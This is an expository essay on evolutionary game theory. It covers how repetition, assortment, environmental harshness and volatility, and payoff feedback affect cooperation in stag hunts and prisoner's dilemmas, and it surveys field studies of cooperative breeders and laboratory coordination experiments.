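Over a lifetime, this is a stag hunt. A player who defects against a cooperator loses more than four rounds of life, while one who cooperates with a defector loses only about a quarter of a round. Cooperation therefore does better once cooperators make up more than about 6% of the population.

Kayser and Lampert find that, depending on the parameters, the repeated game is a stag hunt, remains a prisoner's dilemma, or becomes a game in which cooperating is always better. With two players, a more volatile environment raises the share of cooperators needed at the start for cooperation to spread, and a higher ratio of benefit to cost lowers it. With three players, cooperators can also invade a population of defectors under some conditions.

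Danger can work against cooperation, as the example shows. If every chance of dying doubles, the tipping share rises from about 6% to about 8%, because players have less of a future in which losing their partner could hurt them. Doubling the chances of dying makes the environment harsher. More frequent threats to life make it both harsher and less predictable, so Kayser and Lampert's result is not clear evidence about volatility alone.

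### Harshness in a stag hunt

Lowering every payoff in a stag hunt by the same amount doesn't change the tipping share, but it can change who survives. If everyone needs 3.5 to stay alive, a hunter who gets 3 from a hare dies, while hunters who get 4 each from a shared stag survive.

*Dying to cooperate* (Ibbotson, Jimenez-Romero and Page, 2021) builds this kind of threshold into a simulation. Its grid starts with 100 stag hunters, 100 hare hunters, 100 stags and 100 hares. Hunters wander at random, and their offspring inherit their strategy. Each hunter starts with 20 units of energy, the maximum, and dies on reaching zero. When two stag hunters meet, they search together, and both eat if they find a stag. When a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the stag hunter follows the hare hunter without eating until the hare hunter catches a hare or one of them dies.

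Ibbotson and colleagues varied harshness by changing how much energy each hunter uses per time step, from 0.02 to 0.12. A full store of energy lasts 1,000 steps at the lowest rate and about 170 at the highest. They also varied the value of a stag from one to five times that of a hare. For each combination, they ran the simulation 100 times and recorded whether each type was still alive after 50,000 steps.

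Only stag hunters survived in the harshest environments that anyone could survive. In milder ones they did worse, because they lost time with partners who hunted hares. In a second version, stag hunters could ask what a potential partner was hunting and walk away if the answer was hare. Stag hunters then outcompeted hare hunters in almost every combination, so honest communication helped cooperation in mild environments too.

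In an online version, people controlled a hunter and chose each time between a safer option and a riskier, more rewarding one. They took the risk more often when the environment was harsher and they were close to starving, which makes sense if the safer option, a hare, would no longer save them. Ibbotson and colleagues describe their results as evidence for the role of environmental variability. But they changed the cost of living, which stayed constant within each run, so in the terms used here they studied harshness.

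Harshness can also make cooperation worthwhile by hurting non-cooperators in particular. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose two defectors who meet each get −0.5 instead of 1. Cooperating with a defector still yields 0, so cooperation is now the better reply to defection, and all-defect is no longer an equilibrium. *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* adds such a cost to Hamilton's rule and finds that altruism then requires less relatedness.

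But a harsher environment can also discourage cooperation. In the model of *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs*, the effect depends on how much individuals give up to cooperate and how different the partners are. If the partners are similar, harshness encourages cooperation when it requires a large sacrifice and discourages it when the sacrifice is small. If they are very different, these effects are reversed.

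### Scarcity that moves and populations that shrink

*Environmental variability promotes the evolution of cooperation among geographically dispersed groups* (Inaba and Akiyama, 2024) compares two kinds of volatility. In its model, 100 groups of people are arranged around a circle. The group at the richest spot gets 1 unit of resources per generation, and the amount falls by 0.02 with each step away, reaching zero on the opposite side. Groups need 0.5 units on average.

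Each group also has ties to other groups, initially four, and chooses one of these groups to play with. Cooperators contribute whatever they have above the threshold, and the two groups split the contributions after they are multiplied by a factor *b* between 1 and 2. A contributor gets back only *b*/2 of each unit it puts in, so in a single game it would end up with more by contributing nothing. Groups that end up below the threshold copy the strategy of another group, usually a richer one, cut all their ties and form new ones. All groups start as defectors, and a copying group changes strategy at random 1% of the time.

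When the richest spot never moved, cooperation did not evolve. When it could move by one step per generation, about 10% of groups cooperated. Larger moves led to more cooperation, but beyond a certain point only if *b* was at least 1.8. The total amount of resources stayed the same, so harshness cannot explain the difference.

In the second kind of volatility, the richest spot did not move and the threshold fluctuated around 0.5 for everyone. Cooperation then reached at most about 30%. When the random changes had a standard deviation of 0.1, cooperation rose only if good and bad periods tended to last, which also makes the total fluctuations larger. As with pooling, it mattered whether groups went through bad periods separately or together. But cooperation spreads here through imitation and new ties, not because sharing is each group's best reply. Inaba and Akiyama find that volatility promotes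 cooperation effectively only if groups can change their ties. Even then, the share of cooperators kept rising and falling.

Changes in population size can also sustain cooperation. Gokhale and Hauert (2016), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas*, study groups of up to eight members who can contribute to a common pool. The pool is multiplied and split among everyone, including defectors, who contribute nothing. If the multiplier is 4.2, a contributor in a group of eight gets back about half of their own contribution. Defectors spread, payoffs fall and the population shrinks, which makes groups smaller. In a group of four, contributors get back slightly more than their own contribution, so cooperators can recover, though a population of only defectors dies out.

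Gokhale and Hauert then let the game alternate between two seasons. One has a high multiplier, but each extra contribution adds less than the last. The other has a low multiplier, but each extra contribution adds more than the last. Cooperators and defectors can coexist stably only in the first season. If the seasons change quickly, the population behaves much as it would in the average of the two games and can survive. If they change slowly, it always dies out because it spends too long in the unstable season. Average conditions are the same in both cases, so the difference here comes from how long bad conditions last.

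### Cooperative breeding in the field

Biologists have looked for these effects in cooperative breeders, species in which more than two individuals care for the young. Helpers are often grown offspring who stay to help raise their siblings. *Climate, cooperation and social evolution* (Shen and Rubenstein, 2025) reviews where such species live. Cooperative starlings tend to live where rainfall varies a lot from year to year. Across birds as a whole and across mammals, cooperative breeding is also more common in fluctuating environments. But cooperative hornbills live mostly in stable environments, and cooperative cichlid fish are more likely than other cichlids to live in stable ones.

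Shen and Rubenstein explain this pattern by distinguishing two benefits of living in a group. In a stable, crowded habitat, good territories rarely become vacant, so young animals stay at home and help defend the family's territory, which they may later inherit. In a harsh or fluctuating habitat, animals benefit from doing things together, such as feeding chicks, driving off predators or keeping warm. Shen and Rubenstein expect stable environments to produce groups of relatives, and fluctuating ones to produce more flexible groups that can include strangers. If so, insurance for relatives can't be the whole explanation in fluctuating environments, because Kennedy and colleagues' mechanism works only between relatives, while pooling can also work between strangers.

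The explanation is plausible, but it can account for cooperation in almost any climate, so a map of where cooperative species live is a weak test of it. The map is also weak evidence that volatility favours cooperation, because many fluctuating environments are also harsh. A helper who saves one extra chick in each bad year makes the parents' success less variable but also raises its average, so the ordinary version of Hamilton's rule may be enough to explain the help.

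Better evidence would come from measuring how helpers change both the average and the variance of parents' reproductive success. Kennedy and colleagues list several animals in which helpers seem to reduce the variance, including starlings, woodpeckers, wasps and some bees. For Galápagos mockingbirds, they consider a case in which a helper loses 0.3 offspring and adds 0.3 to the parents' average. Helping would then fail the ordinary rule at any relatedness below 1, but they calculate that selection could still favor it if the environment were volatile enough. This shows that the effect is possible in a real species, but not that it explains why mockingbirds help.

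Cooperation may also influence which environments a species lives in. Shen and Rubenstein report that species that cooperate to cope with harsh conditions have larger ranges and are more numerous than species that don't cooperate. Cooperation that first evolved in a mild climate could therefore have allowed some species to move into harsher or more variable ones. Comparing where species live today cannot rule this out, so biologists have to reconstruct whether the ancestors of each cooperative species began to cooperate before or after they moved.

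## Can cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma be made individually rational?

Cooperation is individually rational if it gives a player at least as high a payoff as defecting, given what the other player does. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs, such as our usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, it never is. Arguments about mutations, contagion or foresight can't change this, because they explain which of several equilibria is selected, and this game has only one. Volatile payoffs can make cooperators outgrow defectors, but defecting still has the higher expected payoff in every encounter.

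Cooperation becomes worthwhile only if something about the situation changes. The players may meet again, so that defecting now reduces their later payoffs. Cooperators may be more likely than defectors to meet other cooperators. The payoffs may depend on earlier behaviour, or change as some other trait evolves. Selection may also favour long-run growth instead of the average payoff, in which case players can gain from pooling their resources.

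### Repeating the game

Suppose two players play another round with probability δ after each one, so that they play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Each player either always defects or uses the grim strategy, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever.

Defecting against a grim player gains 2 in the current round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so grim is a best reply to grim if

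2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, that is, if δ ≥ 0.5.

Against someone who always defects, grim loses 1 in the first round and then does equally well. Always defecting therefore remains an equilibrium at every δ. With δ = 0.8, the game lasts five rounds on average and the expected totals are:

| | Other plays grim | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim** | 15 | 4 |
| **Always defect** | 9 | 5 |

This is a stag hunt, in which playing grim corresponds to hunting stag. Skyrms finds the same idea in Hobbes's reply to the "Foole," who thinks it can be reasonable to break agreements. Hobbes argues that nobody will knowingly cooperate with such a person again. Skyrms points out that this works only if the Foole expects to deal with people who aren't Fooles themselves. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but players still have to trust each other.

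There must also be no known last round. If there is one, both players defect in it, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning leads them to defect in every earlier round.

### When cooperation is risk-dominant

In general, grim gives up 1 against a defector and gains (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) against another grim player. The tipping share of grim players is therefore

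x* = (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1),

which is below one half, making cooperation risk-dominant, when δ is above 0.6.

| Continuation probability δ | Average number of rounds | Tipping share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 14% (1/7) |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6% |

If always defect and grim are the only two strategies in a population of 100 and δ = 0.8, it takes 15 mutations to leave the all-defect state and 85 to leave the all-grim state. The selection arguments that favoured hare in our stag hunt now favour cooperation. With δ between 0.5 and 0.6, they favour defection even though cooperation is an equilibrium. In Skyrms's example, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.6, the tipping share is two thirds, so always defecting is risk-dominant.

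Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give both thresholds for any prisoner's dilemma. Let *g* be the gain from defecting against a cooperator and ℓ the loss from cooperating with a defector, each divided by the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Cooperation is an equilibrium if

δ ≥ g/(1 + g),

and it is risk-dominant against always defecting if

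δ > (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

Here *g* is 1 and ℓ is 1/2. The equilibrium condition doesn't contain ℓ, because two players who are certain to cooperate never suffer the loss from cooperating with a defector. But ℓ matters to a player who is unsure whether the other will cooperate. If a cooperator who met a defector got −3 instead of 0, ℓ would be 2. Cooperation would still be an equilibrium from δ = 0.5, but it would be risk-dominant only above δ = 0.75.

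Spagnolo and Blonski (2001) pointed out in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* that cooperation is often risk-dominated even when it is an equilibrium, including in some cases of collusion between two firms. The best-known source for the stricter threshold is *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011), which derives it from axioms. According to the summary in Breitmoser's *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (2013), one axiom requires cooperation to disappear if the payoff for cooperating with a defector becomes low enough, and another gives equal weight to the gain from exploiting a cooperator and the loss from being exploited.

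A repeated game has infinitely many strategies, so choosing grim for the comparison needs a justification. Harsanyi and Selten's full procedure for comparing equilibria can't provide one, because they defined it only for finite games. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in the published version of the 2001 paper, defend the choice. All strategies that never defect first earn the same against each other, and none of them does better than grim against someone who always defects, so grim gives cooperation its best chance. If cooperation is far from being risky, players can safely use a more forgiving strategy.

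Breitmoser reaches the same threshold without using the grim strategy. He considers players who cooperate with probabilities that depend only on the previous round, and looks for an equilibrium that survives both small disturbances to payoffs and lapses of memory. In that equilibrium, players are likely to cooperate after mutual cooperation and unlikely to after mutual defection. If only one player cooperated, the probability is in between and doesn't depend on which one it was.

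With our payoffs and δ = 0.8, such players could cooperate with probabilities of 100%, 25% and 50% respectively. In this equilibrium, a player's expected discounted payoff is 5 higher with a partner who is certain to cooperate than with one who is certain to defect. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 now but lowers the partner's chance of cooperating next time by 50 percentage points, which reduces the player's future payoff by 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 = 2. Defecting against a defector gains 1 now and lowers that chance by 25 points, which reduces the future payoff by 1. The player is therefore always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, as a player who randomises must be. A lower δ requires larger differences between the probabilities, and below 0.6 they would have to span more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

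### What the folk theorem leaves undecided

According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that are "individually rational", which here means that each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee themselves (1 per round in our dilemma). Mutual cooperation is one of many such outcomes.

For example, two players could take turns exploiting each other, and switch to permanent defection if either refuses a turn as the victim. Each then earns 2.5 per round on average. This is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.25, so players who are too impatient for constant cooperation may still be able to alternate. They could also cooperate in every tenth round and defect in the other nine. This is an equilibrium if δ is above about 0.93, although each player averages only 1.2 per round.

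The theorem does not specify which equilibrium people will play. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who calls the multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". They note that economists often assume, for example when studying collusion between firms, that players will settle on an equilibrium that is best for them. That amounts to assuming payoff dominance, and many of the selection models we have seen contradict this assumption.

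Evolutionary arguments have not settled the question either. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, by Dal Bó and Fréchette, cites several papers in which evolutionarily stable strategies must be cooperative under certain conditions, but also a model by Volij in which always defecting is the only stochastically stable strategy. The players in Volij's model use finite automata, machines with a limited number of internal states that determine each action. The results depend heavily on how a model defines evolutionary stability and how much it penalizes complicated strategies.

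A population of grim players can become vulnerable to defectors if some players start cooperating unconditionally. These players do just as well as grim players as long as nobody defects, so their share can drift upwards by chance. At δ = 0.8, a defector earns 25 on average from an unconditional cooperator but only 9 from a grim player, while grim players earn 15 from each other. Defectors can therefore invade once more than 37.5% of the population cooperates unconditionally. The tipping share of 1/7 is reliable only while most cooperators would retaliate against defection.

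### When the temptation varies

Suppose that the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 4 or 6 with equal probability in each round, instead of always 5, and that both players see it before they choose. When it is 6, a defector gains 3 at once, while the expected loss from ending cooperation is still 2δ/(1 − δ). Mutual cooperation in every round therefore requires δ to be at least 0.6 instead of 0.5. Rounds with the lower payoff don't offset this, because players must be willing to cooperate even when the temptation is highest. If they learned the payoff only after choosing, only the average would matter, and 0.5 would again be enough.

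If δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, two players who always act alike can still cooperate when the temptation is 4 but defect when it is 6. Volatility then halves cooperation even though the average payoffs are unchanged. Volatility also makes cooperation riskier when the temptation is high. If the first round has a temptation of 6, grim is risk-dominant only when δ is above two thirds.

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, apply this argument to firms that collude to keep prices high. (Cooperation here is good for the firms but bad for their customers.) Demand varies at random from period to period, and the firms see it before they set their prices. The working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), gives the condition for keeping the monopoly price. If each of *N* firms earns a profit Π at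 that price, a firm that undercuts the others slightly can take the whole market and earn almost *N*Π. It then loses its share of all future collusive profits, which have a discounted value of *K*. The firms can therefore keep the monopoly price only if

(N − 1)Π ≤ K.

In a boom, Π rises but *K* doesn't, because current demand carries no information about future demand.

Suppose two firms would each earn 1 at the monopoly price in a slump and 3 in a boom, with booms and slumps equally likely. A firm that undercuts in a boom gains 3 but loses an average of 2 in every later period, so the discount factor δ must again be at least 0.6. With constant demand, 0.5 would be enough. If δ is 0.55, the firms can still collude by charging less than the monopoly price in booms, so that each earns about 1.57 instead of 3. If they could charge only the monopoly price or a competitive price that earns no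 profit, they couldn't collude at all, because the profits from slumps alone would be too small to deter undercutting.

Rotemberg and Saloner predict that collusive prices fall in strong booms, whereas many economists expected price wars in recessions. They concede that other models can produce price wars in recessions, but they think the evidence favours their own. They cite price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, both when demand was high, and cement prices, which tended to fall when the economy grew.

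The assumption that shocks are independent matters because, if a boom were likely to last, a firm would also have more future profit to lose by undercutting, and collusion would be easier to sustain in booms.

### Meeting similar players

Cooperation can also pay without any future, if cooperators tend to meet each other. Suppose that each player meets someone of their own type with probability *r* and a random member of the population otherwise. When a share *x* of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 3*r* + 3*x*(1 − *r*) and defectors earn *r* + (1 + 4*x*)(1 − *r*). Cooperators earn more if

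r > (1 + x)/(3 + x).

The right-hand side is one third when cooperators are very rare and one half when nearly everyone cooperates. If *r* is above one half, cooperation always has the higher payoff, and if it is below one third, defection always does. When *r* is between these values, the two types coexist; at *r* = 0.4, for example, a third of the population ends up cooperating. The payoffs in each meeting are the same as before, but a player's own type now affects whom they meet, so it is as if they were playing a different game.

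Relatedness has a similar effect. If a player values a relative's payoff at a fraction *r* of their own, the payoff from an encounter becomes

own payoff + r × partner's payoff.

For full siblings, with *r* = 1/2, mutual cooperation is worth 4.5 to each sibling and mutual defection 1.5. If only one cooperates, the outcome is worth 2.5 to the cooperator and 5 to the defector. Cooperation is now the better reply to a defector, but not to a cooperator. It becomes the better reply to both only if *r* exceeds two thirds.

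For a gift that costs the giver *c* and is worth *b* to the recipient, both formulas reduce to Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*. They disagree in our dilemma because the cost of cooperating depends on what the other player does. With *r* = 1/2, cooperators take over under the assortment formula, whereas the weighted payoffs lead to a mix with two thirds cooperating. If siblings inherit their strategies, the assortment formula is correct because it uses the payoffs that carriers of each strategy actually receive. The weighted payoffs apply to someone who chooses freely and cares about a sibling.

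Cooperators can also come together even if they can't recognise each other. Skyrms describes a model by the biologist John Maynard Smith in which two randomly chosen mice settle in each haystack and their descendants play the prisoner's dilemma there. Each mouse's payoff is its number of offspring. If a cooperator and a defector settle together, the cooperator leaves no offspring, so every mouse in that haystack is a defector from the next generation on. Mice in every haystack then meet only their own type.

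If the farmer clears the haystacks after two generations and the mice mix again, then with our payoffs a cooperator has nine descendants after settling with another cooperator and none after settling with a defector. A defector has five after settling with a cooperator and one after settling with another defector. The founders' game is therefore a stag hunt with a tipping share of one fifth. If the farmer clears the haystacks after only one generation, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

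### When cooperation improves the next game

So far, players who defected could only expect worse treatment from their partner. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues, 2018) studies cases where defection also damages the environment. In a stochastic game, players' actions affect both their current payoffs and which game they play next. For example, suppose a single defection in our dilemma lowers all later payoffs by 1. A player who defects against grim then gets 5 once and 0, instead of 1, in every later round. Cooperation is now an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.4.

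Hilbe and colleagues mostly study players who interact over a very large number of rounds. In each round, a player can pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit, which is *b*₁ in the good game and *b*₂ in the bad one. They play the good game next if both cooperate, and the bad one otherwise. Hilbe and colleagues find that cooperation emerges when win-stay, lose-shift becomes stable. Players using this strategy cooperate if both players made the same choice in the previous round, and defect otherwise.

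Suppose one of two such players defects once while both are cooperating in the good game. The defector gets *b*₁. Both then defect and get nothing, and in the round after that they cooperate in the bad game and get *b*₂ − *c* each. After that, they are back to cooperating in the good game. If nobody had defected, each player would have earned *b*₁ − *c* in all three rounds. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

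3(b₁ − c) ≥ b₁ + (b₂ − c), that is, if 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.

If the game never changes, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are equal and the condition is *b* ≥ 2*c*. With a cost of 1, a benefit of 1.8 in the good game and a benefit of 1.2 in the bad one, neither game supports cooperation by itself. The stochastic game does, because 2*b*₁ − *b*₂ is 2.4, which is more than 2*c* = 2. The bad game's low benefit helps cooperation in this example, and raising it to 1.8 would make defection advantageous again.

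Whether players cooperate depends on how the environment responds to their actions. Hilbe and colleagues compared all eight rules that choose the next game using only the number of players who just cooperated. Players spent more time in the good game under six of these rules, but they cooperated under only two, both of which lead to the good game after mutual cooperation and the bad game after mutual defection. Which game follows when only one player cooperates makes no difference, because both players then defect and earn nothing in either game. In simulations with four players and five possible games, cooperation was most common when any defection immediately led to the worst game, and least common when all five games were equally good.

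Players may not know what state the environment is in. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) find that cooperation sometimes requires this information but is sometimes most common without it.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, extend the idea to networks, with players who always cooperate or always defect. Each pair of neighbours has its own game, which improves if both cooperate. In the gift-giving game just described, two cooperators earn *b*₁ − *c* each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns only *b*₂. If *b*₁ − *b*₂ exceeds *c*, the game becomes a stag hunt. But in a large population where everyone interacts with everyone, a single cooperator has a better chance of taking over than under random drift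 alone only if *b*₁ − *b*₂ exceeds 3*c*, which also follows from the one-third law.

Networks make cooperation easier. In one simulated network where a few individuals had many neighbours, cooperation with a cost of 1 needed a benefit of about 9.92 if the game never changed. If the game could switch between a good game and a bad one whose benefit was lower by 1, a benefit of 6.84 in the good game was enough. Cooperation could thus succeed with benefits of 7 and 6, although neither would have been enough in a constant game.

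But the same feedback makes cooperation harder in the snowdrift game, where a single cooperator produces a benefit for both players, as when one driver clears a road that two drivers need. If only one player cooperates, the pair moves to the bad game, so the cooperator's own benefit shrinks too. In the gift-giving game, a lone cooperator receives nothing in either the good or the bad game, so the move hurts only the defector. Zhang and colleagues also find that the feedback hinders cooperation in a public goods game, in which two players split whatever they produce.

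In these results, the environment changes because of what the players do, so it can reward cooperation and penalise defection. The results are therefore not evidence that volatility helps cooperation. Zhang and colleagues also consider games that change at random, regardless of behaviour. If the benefit of cooperating varies in this way, cooperation is easiest when the players always stay in the best game.

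### When the payoffs evolve

Payoffs can also change when the players' bodies change. Király, Varga and Garay (2026), in *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game*, model pairs of predators that happen to hunt the same herd. Each predator either stalks its prey or chases it openly. Chasing is harder on the predator, but it is the cooperative action because it disrupts the herd and makes a kill more likely for both hunters.

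The predators' size also evolves, but more slowly than their behaviour. In the paper's numerical example, a predator of size *m* can kill prey of size *m*³ but eat only *m*, so large predators leave food behind. An unsuccessful partner can eat these leftovers. The table shows a predator's payoff at three sizes, calculated from the paper's formulas:

| Size | Both chase | Chase while the other stalks | Stalk while the other chases | Both stalk |
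|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.14 |

At a prey size of 0.9, the predators are in a prisoner's dilemma. Stalking gives each a higher payoff whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both chased than if they both stalked. At 1.2, chasing is the better reply to a stalker, because a chaser who fails can eat the stalker's leftovers. The population then contains both behaviours. From about 1.41, one kill can feed two predators. Chasing then gives a higher payoff than stalking against a stalker and the same payoff against a chaser, so everyone chases. The paper calls this a harmony game, because what is best for each predator is also best for the pair.

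Predators that start above a size of about 0.58 keep growing, because larger ones catch enough extra food to cover their higher costs. They grow even when all of them stalk, so selection for cooperation isn't the cause. Smaller predators shrink and never reach the dilemma. Király and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate what can happen, without fitting them to any real species, and with other numbers large predators might not end up chasing together. Their model also places no limit on how large a predator can become.

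## Which equilibrium do people reach in experiments?

In laboratory stag hunts, some groups end up hunting stag and others hare, and neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance reliably predicts which. The tipping share predicts the outcome better, as people hunt stag more often when it is low. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled data from eight earlier experiments, in which 970 people played stag hunts with changing partners and no communication.

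Eight of the 90 sessions used our stag hunt, apart from a change of scale. In the first round, 60% of the players hunted stag, which is below the tipping share of 75%. A large population that started at 60% and always chose best replies would end up hunting hare. But in the eighth round, an average of 56% still hunted stag, with sessions ranging from 0% to 100%.

In the two games where stag was risk-dominant, 96% and 100% of players hunted stag by the eighth round. Where hare was risk-dominant, the figure ranged from 0% to 90% across games. Players can therefore settle on stag even when it isn't risk-dominant, although they often don't.

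### Sixteen hunts at once

Most of these earlier games had tipping shares between two thirds and 80%, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran an experiment with a wider range. In each of 15 rounds, 70 students played 16 different stag hunts at once with a partner they had not met before. Two stag hunters always got 90 points each and two hare hunters got 60 each. The other two payoffs varied. The table shows nine of the games:

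| Hare against stag | Stag against hare | Tipping share | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 10 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 65 | 40 | 44% | 73% | 84% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 30 | 55% | 56% | 36% |
| 65 | 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

The differences between games grew with experience. By the last round, stag was nearly universal in the game with the lowest tipping share and rare in the one with the highest. But a tipping share just below one half did not guarantee a high share of stag. In the game with a tipping share of 43%, one session reached more than 90% stag while another fell below 20%.

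The game with a tipping share of 80% doesn't fit the pattern, since half of the players still hunted stag in the last round. This may be because a player who chooses wrongly in that game loses at most 20 points, less than in any of the other games.

Another 134 students played only one stag hunt per round, with a tipping share of either 40% or 62%. In both cases, stag hunting was more common than when people played the same game alongside 15 similar games. With the tipping share of 62%, it increased with experience and reached high levels, even though hare was risk-dominant. Giving people five actions instead of two hardly changed this, so the complexity of the task doesn't seem to explain the difference, but the other games on the screen might. In van Damme and Carlsson's theory, what people do in one game depends on what they would do in similar ones, and people who see 16 similar games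 at once may reason this way.

The "risk" in risk dominance has little to do with a dislike of gambling. In some sessions, players earned chances of winning $35 instead of earning money directly, which should make them indifferent to risk. By the last round, their choices did not differ significantly from those of players who earned money directly.

### Does the size of the incentive matter?

The tipping share depends on the ratio between the losses from the two possible wrong choices, so doubling both losses leaves it unchanged. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) tested whether the size of the losses also matters. They used three games with a tipping share of 80%, each played by eight groups of eight people for 75 rounds. The loss from hunting hare when the partner hunts stag was 0.09, 0.2 or 2 times the gain from everyone switching from hare to stag. The loss from hunting stag when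 the partner hunts hare was four times as large in each game.

People hunted stag less often when incentives were stronger. In the data from Dal Bó and colleagues, 55% hunted stag in the eighth round of the middle game, compared with 31% in the game with the largest losses. The rates already differed in the first round, at 70% and 53%.

But the games also differed in how safe hare was. The partner's choice changed a hare hunter's payoff two thirds as much as a stag hunter's in the game with the smallest losses, but only one ninth as much in the game with the largest losses. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separates the two effects. When the relative variation stayed the same, larger incentives had no effect on choices. When the incentives stayed the same and hare became relatively safer, hare hunting increased sharply. The apparent effect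 of incentives may therefore have been an effect of hare's safety.

### When everyone has to cooperate

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the best-known experiment on larger groups, which Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published in 1990. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, and a player's payoff in dollars was

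0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

If everyone chooses an effort of 7, each player gets $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each gets $0.70. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 gets $0.10. Any effort is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and the equilibrium where everyone chooses 7 is payoff-dominant.

The players began with widely different efforts, but within ten rounds 72% of them had dropped to 1. Van Huyck and colleagues then made effort free, so that nobody could lose by choosing 7, and 96% chose it by the fifth round. When effort became costly again, the players dropped back even faster than before, with 84% choosing 1 within five rounds. They had evidently understood the game, but having just coordinated on 7 did not keep them there.

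In pairs that stayed together, 90% reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds, but efforts showed no clear trend in pairs that changed every round.

The tipping share explains much of this. For two players who choose between 7 and 1, it is one half, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. In a group of 15, choosing 7 is worthwhile only if the probability that all 14 others choose 7 is at least one half. If they choose independently, each must be at least 95% likely to choose 7. Crawford points out that evolutionary models lead to a similar result. In a large group, one person choosing low effort makes low effort the better choice for everyone, so the best equilibrium is unstable.

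The tipping share doesn't explain why fixed pairs did so much better than changing ones. A player with a fixed partner can accept a loss now to encourage the partner to choose 7 later. Models of random matching leave this out. Similarly, Dal Bó and colleagues report that in stag hunts with a tipping share of 80%, people hunted stag more often in experiments where they could expect to meet the same partner more often.

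Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a version in which payoffs depended on the median effort of a group of nine, so no single player could ruin the result for everyone. These groups nearly always settled on the first-round median within ten rounds. As in the models with large populations and rare mutations, history determined the outcome over any period the experimenters could observe.

### Circles and lattices

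Ellison's theory predicts that the risk-dominant action spreads quickly if people interact only with a few neighbours on a circle. *Coordination and local interaction* (Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus, 1998) compared such circles with fixed groups of three in which everyone plays with everyone. *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* (Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser, 2000) added larger neighbourhoods and a lattice (a grid whose opposite edges join up).

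In all of these games, stag pays 90 against stag and 10 against hare, while hare pays 60 against stag and 80 against hare. The tipping share is 70%. In the 1998 experiment, players received only the lower of their payoffs from their two neighbours, which raises the tipping share to about 80%. In the later games, they received the average. Eight populations played each version for 20 rounds:

| Arrangement | Payoff | Stag choices over 20 rounds | Populations that ever reached all-stag | Populations that ever reached all-hare |
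|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups of 3 | lower | 85% | 7 | 2 |
| Circle of 8, two neighbours | lower | 25% | 1 | 8 |
| Fixed groups of 3 | average | 88% | 8 | 1 |
| Circle of 8, two neighbours | average | 72% | 5 | 2 |
| Circle of 16, four neighbours | average | 66% | 4 | 1 |
| Lattice of 16, four neighbours | average | 39% | 1 | 5 |

The 1998 results match the theory well. Fixed groups quickly coordinated on stag, and all eight circles reached all-hare at some point. (The later paper is inconsistent about how many circles also ended there. It gives the number as eight in one place and four in another.)

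With average payoffs, which are closer to Ellison's model, the results fit the model's predictions much less well. Five of the eight circles reached all-stag early, and four of them stayed there until the end. The remaining difference between circles and fixed groups could be due to chance.

Stag survived on these circles because many players with one stag-hunting and one hare-hunting neighbour did not choose their best reply. Such a player gets 70 from hare and 50 from stag, and hare spreads around Ellison's circle because these players switch to it. In the experiment, players in this situation who had just hunted stag did so again about 80% of the time. This may have been inertia, or a willingness to accept a lower payoff in the hope of bringing the neighbour back to stag. Players with one neighbour of each kind chose hare 40% of the time in the first ten rounds and 60% in the last ten,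 so longer sessions might have come closer to the theory's prediction.

Neighbourhood size had no lasting effect on the share of stag choices, which was about the same with four neighbours as with two. In theory, stag should be safer with four, since a single hare hunter is then not enough to make anyone else switch.

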